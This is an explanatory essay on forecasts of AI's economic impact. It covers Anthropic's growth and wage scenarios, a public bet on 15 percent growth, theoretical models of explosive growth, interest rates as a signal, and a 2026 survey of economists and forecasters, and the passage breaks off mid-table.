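The modest scenario adds the equivalent of ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Only the extreme scenario meets the productivity threshold for transformative AI, with total factor productivity growing by 7.3 percent in the last year, compared with 1 percent without AI.

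Acemoglu's 0.66 percent covers TFP alone, so it is not comparable with these GDP figures. MIT Stone Center converts the scenarios' TFP gains to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. On this measure, Acemoglu's estimate falls below the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's falls between the substantial and the extreme. The extreme scenario reaches 32 percent because the capital stock is also 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. By a rough calculation, the extra capital adds more to GDP than the TFP gain does.

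Wages diverge in the extreme scenario because the two kinds of work complement each other. If AI makes designs and permits for buildings cheap, customers order more buildings, and builders become scarce. Office workers cannot quickly become builders, so builders' pay rises and office pay falls. The cognitive wage is 11.5 percent below its path without AI, which rises by nearly 2 percent a year, so it is slightly lower than it was in mid-2026. There are also 21.5 percent fewer cognitive jobs, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

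Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. Nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Anthropic estimates that a government transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of the US pension and elderly healthcare programmes combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But if AI were only as capable as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and capital expanded slowly, GDP would rise by 7.2 percent and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

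Anthropic's checks suggest that its wage results are much less robust than its output results. The baseline assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. That is more growth than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. Anthropic justifies the assumption by noting that world markets finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. In the extreme scenario, the baseline puts the average wage 10 percent above its path without AI. If the 3 percent figure is lowered to 1 percent, the average wage is 9 percent below that path, though GDP is still 21 percent above its own. If capital is available without limit, the average wage is 30 percent above its path.

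How fast pay adjusts matters just as much for cognitive workers. If their pay adjusts at once, their wages fall 42 percent below the path without AI, and hardly anyone is unemployed. If wages are very rigid, they end up 3 percent above that path, and 24 percent of cognitive workers are out of work. GDP varies much less across these cases, from 29 to 37 percent above the path without AI. So a forecaster could get the technology and the growth rate right and still not know whether the average worker will be paid more or less.

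The fall in the labour share from 60 percent to 45 percent is more robust, since the share ends between 41 and 49 percent under different assumptions about capital. But the 60 percent is only a conventional round number, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which is defined differently, is already about 53 percent.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots, so AI can take over office work but not plumbing. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for stopping at 2030. The omission also affects the headline results, because wages outside cognitive work rise by a third only if machines can't do that work.

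The model also leaves out the effects of falling demand. In a real recession, people who lose their jobs spend less, which puts other people out of work. Without this effect, the model's unemployment figures may be too low. The model also assumes that a displaced accountant who finds work as an electrician earns a full electrician's wage from the first day, which understates what displaced workers lose. It omits the spending boom from building data centres, which would raise output, as well as financial crises, politics and catastrophes, any of which could outweigh the effects it does include. For example, a legislature that banned AI from certain professions would change how much people use it far more than a change in its price would.

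Research plays only a small role in the model. AI raises GDP, research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, and the larger budget slowly produces more ideas. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. This small effect is in tension with the public summary, where Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The economists answer that the assumed productivity gain on each task already includes any such improvement. They accept that their figure for research is probably a lower bound, because new ideas do not improve automation in the model.

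Anthropic also published objections from its outside reviewers. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme case a thought experiment rather than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already showed. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Using scenarios without probabilities

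Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, but in August 2026 it surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. In the model, the median respondent's expectations imply GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. These results describe public opinion but give little evidence about which scenario will happen. Only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needs, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it.

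Scenarios can still help planners know what to watch. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, recommended tracking AI's performance on work tasks, investment in chips and research, adoption by firms, and productivity and employment statistics. The Anthropic model gives such indicators numerical values. On its adoption curves, the share of suitable work that people do with AI rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to about 12 percent a year later in the modest scenario, 16 percent in the substantial and 19 percent in the extreme. Those differences are large enough to see in principle, but the 10 percent starting point is itself a judgement. Surveys found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, and the economists lowered that number because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work. It will take longer to distinguish the scenarios by GDP, since almost all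 of the divergence comes after 2027.

Planners can also look for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, rates eleven economic policies on their durability across scenarios, their effects on welfare and people's agency, and their feasibility. A policy is durable if a government would not regret it whichever future arrived. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share, and similarly calls policies that hold up across scenarios "especially valuable".

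*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper with the same title as the essay, uses an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low incomes and gradually reduces the payment as people earn more. Suppose the scheme pays $12,000 to someone with no earnings and takes back 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $24,000. Few people would claim if AI changed little, but total payments would rise without a new law if millions lost their jobs.

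However, a tax may stop covering the benefit it funds. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment would triple, but a payroll tax would raise about as much as it would without AI because total labour income barely changes. The scheme could continue only if the government could also tax capital income, which accounts for nearly all the growth.

Governments can instead match policies to scenarios and wait to see which scenario occurs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance in a less severe case, and turns to new taxes and ways of sharing income, such as a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, if unemployment becomes unprecedented. Waiting avoids spending on a disaster that doesn't happen. But a new tax or public investment fund can take years to set up, and the extreme scenario unfolds in less than four years.

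Few policies are best in every scenario, and when none is, the choice depends on probabilities. Suppose a programme would waste $10 billion if change were modest but prevent $100 billion of losses if it were extreme. Considering only those two outcomes, the programme is worth having if the chance of the extreme one is above about 9 percent. To decide, officials only need to agree on whether the chance is above that threshold, which is much easier to settle than whether it is 15 percent or 40.

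A policy can also look durable only because every scenario omits the same possibility. Retraining office workers as electricians does well in all three of Anthropic's scenarios because wages outside cognitive work rise in each. If capable robots arrived a few years later, many of those workers could lose their jobs again. A government considering this programme would need to test it against a scenario with robots, which the current model cannot produce.

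## Whether growth will exceed 15 percent a year

Growth models in which machines do physical as well as office work can produce far faster growth than Anthropic's extreme scenario. In August 2026, five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether such growth will come soon. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andrew Ho bet that US real GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that growth will reach 15 percent in at least one of those years.

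### The terms of the bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of their bet. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Growth is measured from the peak so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified when the government first publishes figures for the end of 2033.

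MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000. Someone who cared only about expected dollars would join them if the chance of such growth were above 60/300, or 20 percent. But an extra dollar is probably worth less to people made richer by a boom. If a dollar would be worth half as much to Albanie after a boom, he should want the bet only if he puts the chance above one in three. By the same reasoning, Ho might take the other side if he puts the chance anywhere below one in three, so the odds are only a rough guide to what either man believes.

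Reaching 15 percent growth would be more informative than not reaching it. Suppose an optimist gives it a 30 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 3 percent. Reaching it would favour the optimist by ten to one, while not reaching it would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to one (0.97 to 0.70). Moll would also win if incomes grew by 10 percent a year and nearly doubled by the deadline, or if growth first reached 15 percent in 2034.

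A win for MacAskill's side would not show that the growth could last. US real GDP grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when the government put idle workers and factories into war production, and then the surge ended. A rush to build data centres and robot factories might cause a similar surge for a year.

### Machines that build machines

In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) says AI could speed up growth in two ways, through machines that reproduce themselves and through machines that improve themselves. The distinction comes from Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the theory. In most of the models it covers, self-reproducing machines raise growth and lower the labour share, and self-improving machines raise growth further.

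Capital normally runs into diminishing returns because it needs people. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its tenth oven and almost nothing from its thirtieth. If the ovens could run themselves, the thirtieth would bake as much as the first. Output would then rise in proportion to capital, and the economy would grow at the rate

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

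Suppose people save a quarter of output, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. These are ordinary figures for a rich country, and they give

0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05 ≈ 3.3 percent

So full automation need not produce an explosion. The result depends on how much the new machines produce for what they cost. A robot that costs $50,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year yields its own value annually, and if all capital did that, growth would be

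0.25 × 1 − 0.05 = 20 percent

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| $0.60 | 10% | 25% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 45% |

For MacAskill to win the bet at a saving rate of 25 percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce about 80 cents a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate an upper limit on growth. If machines did all the work and production shifted towards the industries needed to build more machines, the economy could double in about a year. This assumes no new technology apart from the automation itself.

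Even growth at that speed would take time to show up in the national figures. If a self-reproducing sector made up 1 percent of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 2 percent, total growth would not pass 15 percent until the sixth year. To decide the bet, such a sector would have to reach 1 percent of US output by about the end of 2027.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these models depend on constant returns to capital. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows. That is true in the very long run, but it matters little over a decade or two. Suppose that each 1 percent of extra capital raises output by 0.95 percent instead of 1 percent, and that capital initially grows at 20 percent a year. When the capital stock is ten times as large, it is still growing at 17 percent a year. Preventing a boom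 would take a much bigger departure from constant returns.

### Machines that do research

Economists who study growth usually describe research with an equation like this one:

new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × Q^φ

R is the amount of research effort and Q is the stock of ideas that already exist. The exponent λ measures how far extra researchers duplicate each other's work, with a value of one meaning that they don't. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy ones have gone. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier evidence that research has become less productive. Dividing both sides by Q then gives

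growth rate of ideas = constant × R / Q³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. People have managed this so far by training more researchers, but the number of researchers can't grow much faster than the population forever.

AI that does research would change this, because better ideas would then produce more research. Suppose a 1 percent rise in Q raises R by η percent. If η is below 3, the loop alone cannot keep growth going. If it is exactly 3, growth is steady. If it is above 3, every advance speeds up the next one, and growth accelerates without limit. For other values of the exponents, the condition is

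λ × η + φ > 1

Mathematically, output then becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen, because energy and materials would run short first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes such an explosion from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without outside growth in labour or computing power. Shortages of people, computing power or data could break this feedback loop, although a richer economy could buy more computers and collect more data.

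### The case for an explosion

Tom Davidson studied these loops in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he estimated a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time to produce 30 percent growth by 2100. If it did, he thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that such growth would follow, so his overall estimate was above 10 percent for the whole century. MacAskill's side needs a lower rate of growth, but within only seven years.

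Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the usual objections to explosive growth and found that many lacked numbers. For example, critics say that land, minerals or the laws of physics would limit growth, but they seldom estimate how large the economy could get before reaching those limits. A shortage that stops the economy at a hundred times its present size would not prevent thirty years of very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu still thought explosive growth was far from certain.

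Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider several kinds of research together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better software can help engineers design better chips, which can help write better software, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can become explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none does so alone. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. They call the simulation simple, and they calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress, so it assumes that those trends continue.

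### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, model the same loops and get much slower growth. They put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's model, so the scarce tasks, which they call weak links, hold back output more. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

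where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18 percent.

"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because it means that the displaced office workers, and the capital they used, sit idle. If they all moved to other tasks and were fully productive there, output would rise by another half, and the total gain would be nearly 80 percent. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. Even the larger gain would add less than 9 percentage points a year to growth if it were spread evenly over the seven years of the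 bet, but MacAskill could win if most of it came in a year or two.

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread over time, in research as well as production. They ran it at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in US business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people at a given task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2% | 4.2% |
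| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | not in this century | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Moll would win in both simulations. The faster one already looks too fast, because it has the US economy growing by at least 4 percent a year from 2020, which has not happened. In both simulations, long-run growth depends on whether AI can eventually do every task. If it can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slower simulation, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so forecasters could not tell from decades of growth figures which one was coming.

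The historical evidence behind the model is thin. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If automation actually proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. In March 2026, the fastest case had growth of nearly 10 percent in 2040. By July, that figure was 13 percent, according to a reply titled *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The reply itself forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

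That reply disputes the model's assumption of a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always had to do in some form. If AI makes new kinds of goods that need no scarce human work, buyers may switch to them and avoid the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new goods and report that it gave many of the same predictions, but they left it for future research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

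In another reply, *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, the research group Epoch AI added several obstacles to its own growth model, including the pessimistic assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth in the model still exploded around the point where AI could do all valuable work. When AI did 40 percent of tasks, world output grew by 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak but still below the bet's threshold.

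### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows an explosion, and even that AI's capabilities are already exploding. They doubt that double-digit growth will follow in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. In their view, five things would all have to go right:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, including small firms and hospitals as well as software companies.
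- People keep spending heavily on what machines make. If they spend the savings on housing in good locations or on care from other people, the fast-growing sectors become a small part of the total.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of what the economy gains.
- AI automates research and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions has a 70 percent chance given that the others hold, the chance of all five is 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. We therefore can't infer much from the number of conditions without estimating the chance of each. The conditions are also probably related, since an AI able to run a hospital could probably do a good deal of research as well.

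The case for requiring all five is also weaker than it looks. If robots were cheap enough, machines that build machines could produce 20 percent growth with no speed-up in research, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Very fast research might itself give firms a reason to automate quickly.

The argument about buyers goes back at least to the writer Martin Ford. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes him. Workers are also customers, so firms may lose sales if workers lose their wages. Owners of capital could spend the money instead or invest it in more machines, but they would invest only if they expected someone to eventually want what the machines make. Governments could make up some of the shortfall with transfers, and Korinek considers fiscal policy a better tool for this than interest rates.

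Research may also have weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the speed-up in any field depends on how many research tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are. If clinical trials take half the time needed to develop a drug, doing all the other work instantly would only double the pace. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring its harms sooner. A hacker can do great damage by breaking just one link, such as the payment system, whereas growth requires improving nearly all of them.

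Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation reaches the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same implication. Both sides therefore expect explosive growth once machines can do everything, and the disagreement that matters for the bet is about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks.

### From growth rates to levels

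Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. They contrast this with predictions by people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

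A slow start would raise the growth rate needed in later years. If growth stayed at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to average almost 25 percent a year over the next ten for income to reach ten times today's level by year 15.

This is a useful check on anyone who says "15 percent" without thinking about what it means, but it is weaker as evidence that such growth won't happen. People judge which levels are plausible from a lifetime of slow growth, so they would probably reject a tenfold rise whether or not it was coming, just as a British farm labourer in 1800 would hardly have believed how his descendants live now.

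### What GDP could miss

AI might also transform people's lives without changing GDP very much. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by how much people spend on it. If a good becomes so cheap that total spending on it falls, its weight falls too, even if people consume far more of it.

Suppose an industry starts at 5 percent of spending, its output doubles every year, its share of spending halves every year, and nothing else changes. Under the averaging method that US statisticians use, the industry adds about 3 percent to GDP in the first year, then about half as much each year as the year before. After ten years it produces a thousand times as much, but GDP is only about 6 percent higher. The investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit US growth because AI systems were processing 25 times as much text as a year earlier. Official figures released that day showed the economy growing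 at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Huxiu, *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长*, 2026).

The shrinking weight reflects how little people value more of what they already have in abundance, so it is not really a mistake. This is the weak-links argument in another form. GDP's treatment of free and new goods is a more serious failure. Like free legal advice from an AI system, a $100 pill that replaces a $30,000 operation may lower measured GDP while leaving patients better off. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that discussions of AI pay far less attention to health than to jobs and output, though many of the gains may come in health.

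GDP can also grow faster than living standards because it includes investment. If an economy devoted half its output to robots that build more robots, GDP could grow very fast while household consumption stayed flat.

Some forecasters have looked for other measures. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent by 2043. A jump in energy use would be visible regardless of how prices are measured, although AI might create a great deal of value without one. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have tried to measure the "AI economy" separately from the rest, which could reveal rapid growth while it is still too small to affect the national total.

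### Interest rates as a forecast

Few people bet on growth directly, but every buyer of a long-term bond takes a position on it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to see whether markets expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. So does someone who expects to be dead. In either case, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simple version,

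real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth of consumption + yearly chance of catastrophe

If impatience is 1 percent, the real interest rate is about 3 percent when people expect growth of 2 percent and about 16 percent when they expect growth of 15 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and found that higher real rates had tended to go with faster growth. Because real rates were low when they wrote in 2023, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades.

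Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded around 2 percent above inflation for much of 2025, up from about minus 1 percent in 2021. Most of that rise came in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, so it is hard to attribute to expectations about AI. Yields would also be far higher than 2 percent if investors expected explosive growth.

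Economists disagree about how much to infer from this. In Korinek's account, investment in AI pushes interest rates up by raising the demand for savings, but workers who fear for their jobs save more and push rates down. In his model of an economy run by machines, the real rate equals the output of a unit of capital minus depreciation, which would be 95 percent a year with the figures that gave 20 percent growth. Rates might therefore stay low during the disruption and rise steeply only once machines were doing most of the work. The bond market could also be wrong. A fund manager who was sure of a boom in 2032 might lose money and clients for years before bond prices moved in her favor.

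The test is also much less sensitive to a small chance of a short boom than to a widely expected long one. Under the simple formula above, with ordinary growth of 2 percent, a ten-year bond's yield would be about 6 percentage points higher if investors were certain of five years of 15 percent growth during the decade. A one-in-five chance of the same boom would add a little under 1 point. A one-in-five chance of a single year at 15 percent, which is all MacAskill's side needs, would add about a quarter of a point. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move yields by that much in a few weeks.

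## The 2026 survey of economists, AI staff and superforecasters

Bond yields are at best indirect evidence of what people expect from AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, directly asked economists, people who work on AI, members of the public and superforecasters for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions a few months to a few years ahead. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, close to the recent rate. Assuming that AI overtakes people at most kinds of work by 2030, the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was still only 3.5 percent a year.

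### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, completed the survey. After removing people who did not meet the entry criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They mostly report results for the last two groups together, as "AI experts". Of the 54 superforecasters they tried to recruit, 38 took part, and 401 members of the public also completed the survey.

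With so few replies, the sample may not resemble the profession. The researchers invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics and other prominent economists, but only two of them are among the final 69. The economists who took part were younger than those invited and had published less. Only 35 percent were from North America, although the questions were about the United States. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to economists from the experience levels and continents with the lowest response rates. But weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. The survey took eight hours on average, and an economist willing to spend that long on questions about AI may have unusual views about it.

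Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and ten of them could win $500 for the best written reasons. No payment depended on accuracy. Waiting until 2050 to award an accuracy prize would be impractical, but some questions came due much sooner, including one on unemployment in March 2026. Paying for good reasons encourages people to think, but it may favor forecasts that are easy to defend.

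### Three levels of AI progress

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | No freelance engineer outperforms AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Largely autonomous laboratories improve solar cells | Work that took years takes days, weeks or months |
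| Robots | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Robots do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home, faster than most people |
| Average probability: economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not cover adoption, so each respondent had to judge how quickly firms and households would use the available AI.

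Respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match. The instructions included the forecasts of an earlier group of 361 experts, which were 29.8 percent for slow, 47.9 percent for moderate and 22.3 percent for rapid. The economists' average was almost identical for moderate, but about eight points higher for slow and eight points lower for rapid. They may have used the earlier figures as a starting point, but they did not just copy them.

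Opinion may also have shifted during the survey. In February 2026 the researchers gave a shorter version to a separate panel. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The two samples differ, so the gap may not be due to timing. The panel's growth forecasts were close to those in the main survey.

### Growth, work and wealth

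All the economic figures below are medians. "Rapid" means that the respondent assumed the rapid scenario, and the other rows are unconditional forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–29, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
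| Yearly growth, 2045–49, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050, rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050, rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists gave AI a 61 percent chance of making at least moderate progress and still expected ordinary growth. These answers are consistent, because they thought that even fast progress would add little by 2030. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent for the slow scenario, 2.6 for the moderate and 3.3 for the rapid. Weighting these by their average probabilities gives

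0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

The survey's forecasts look more cautious than they are when compared with past growth, because official forecasters expect growth to slow, largely as the population ages. The two long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues cite put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent a year, about a point below the economists' 2.5 percent.

Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The median economist expects it to be 55 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 59.2 percent in the slow one. The researchers attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs in the rapid scenario to AI. They apply the 4.2-point gap between the scenarios to 270 million people, which gives about 11 million, and round down. This calculation treats every difference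 between the two scenarios as an effect of AI.

The richest tenth of American households held 71 percent of the country's wealth in 2023, and last held 80 percent in 1939. Superforecasters expect this share to rise much less than the other groups do. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect workers to receive 40 percent of output by 2050 and unemployment to be 8 percent, while economists expect workers to receive 45 percent and unemployment to be 6 percent. Most groups expect almost no change in life satisfaction.

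These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The median economist gave an 80 percent confidence range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. The economists' pooled forecast for that scenario gave about a 14 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent.

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would be adopted slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers were. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Karger and colleagues report that a few of these respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or even that the United States would still exist.

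The survey's forecasts for particular kinds of work differ from the results of Anthropic's model, in which office workers lose and builders gain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of the labour force in manufacturing, construction and mining to fall from 13 percent to 8 percent by 2050, while the share in business and analytical jobs stays near 20 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots and Anthropic's model does not. The economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 showed no relationship to the AI exposure ratings that Acemoglu used in his productivity estimate. However, each economist saw only ten of the 43 occupation groups, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

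Economists and the public made similar economic forecasts but disagreed about policy. Economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise labor force participation by 2 percentage points under rapid AI progress, more than any of the other five policies they considered. Yet only 13.7 percent of them supported it, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. The policy economists supported most was retraining for displaced workers, at 71.8 percent.

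### Splitting up the variance

Two economists can forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. They used the law of total variance, which applies to any set of numbers sorted into groups:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

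Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The researchers sorted the forecasts by scenario and by forecaster, which splits the total variance into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. From those two ranges and each person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what that person must believe about growth if progress is not rapid. They left out inconsistent answers, which removed 7 percent of the economists' forecasts and 38 percent of the public's for growth to 2030.

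Their paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how unsure each forecaster is.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% ± 0.9 | 2% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Together they give rapid progress an average chance of 25 percent. A accounts for four-fifths of that chance, so their pooled forecast of growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. The pooled forecast otherwise is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent, which leaves a gap of 5.36 points between the scenarios. The four parts are then:

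- Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47
- Disagreement about growth within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 ≈ 0.19, where 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of A's and B's central forecasts in each scenario
- Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen: 5.36² × 0.165 ≈ 4.74, where 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9
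- Disagreement about which scenario will happen: 5.36² × 0.15² ≈ 0.65, because each forecaster's probability is 15 points from the average

The total is about 6.05. The table shows each part as a share of the total, next to the results for the economists in the survey.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
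| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
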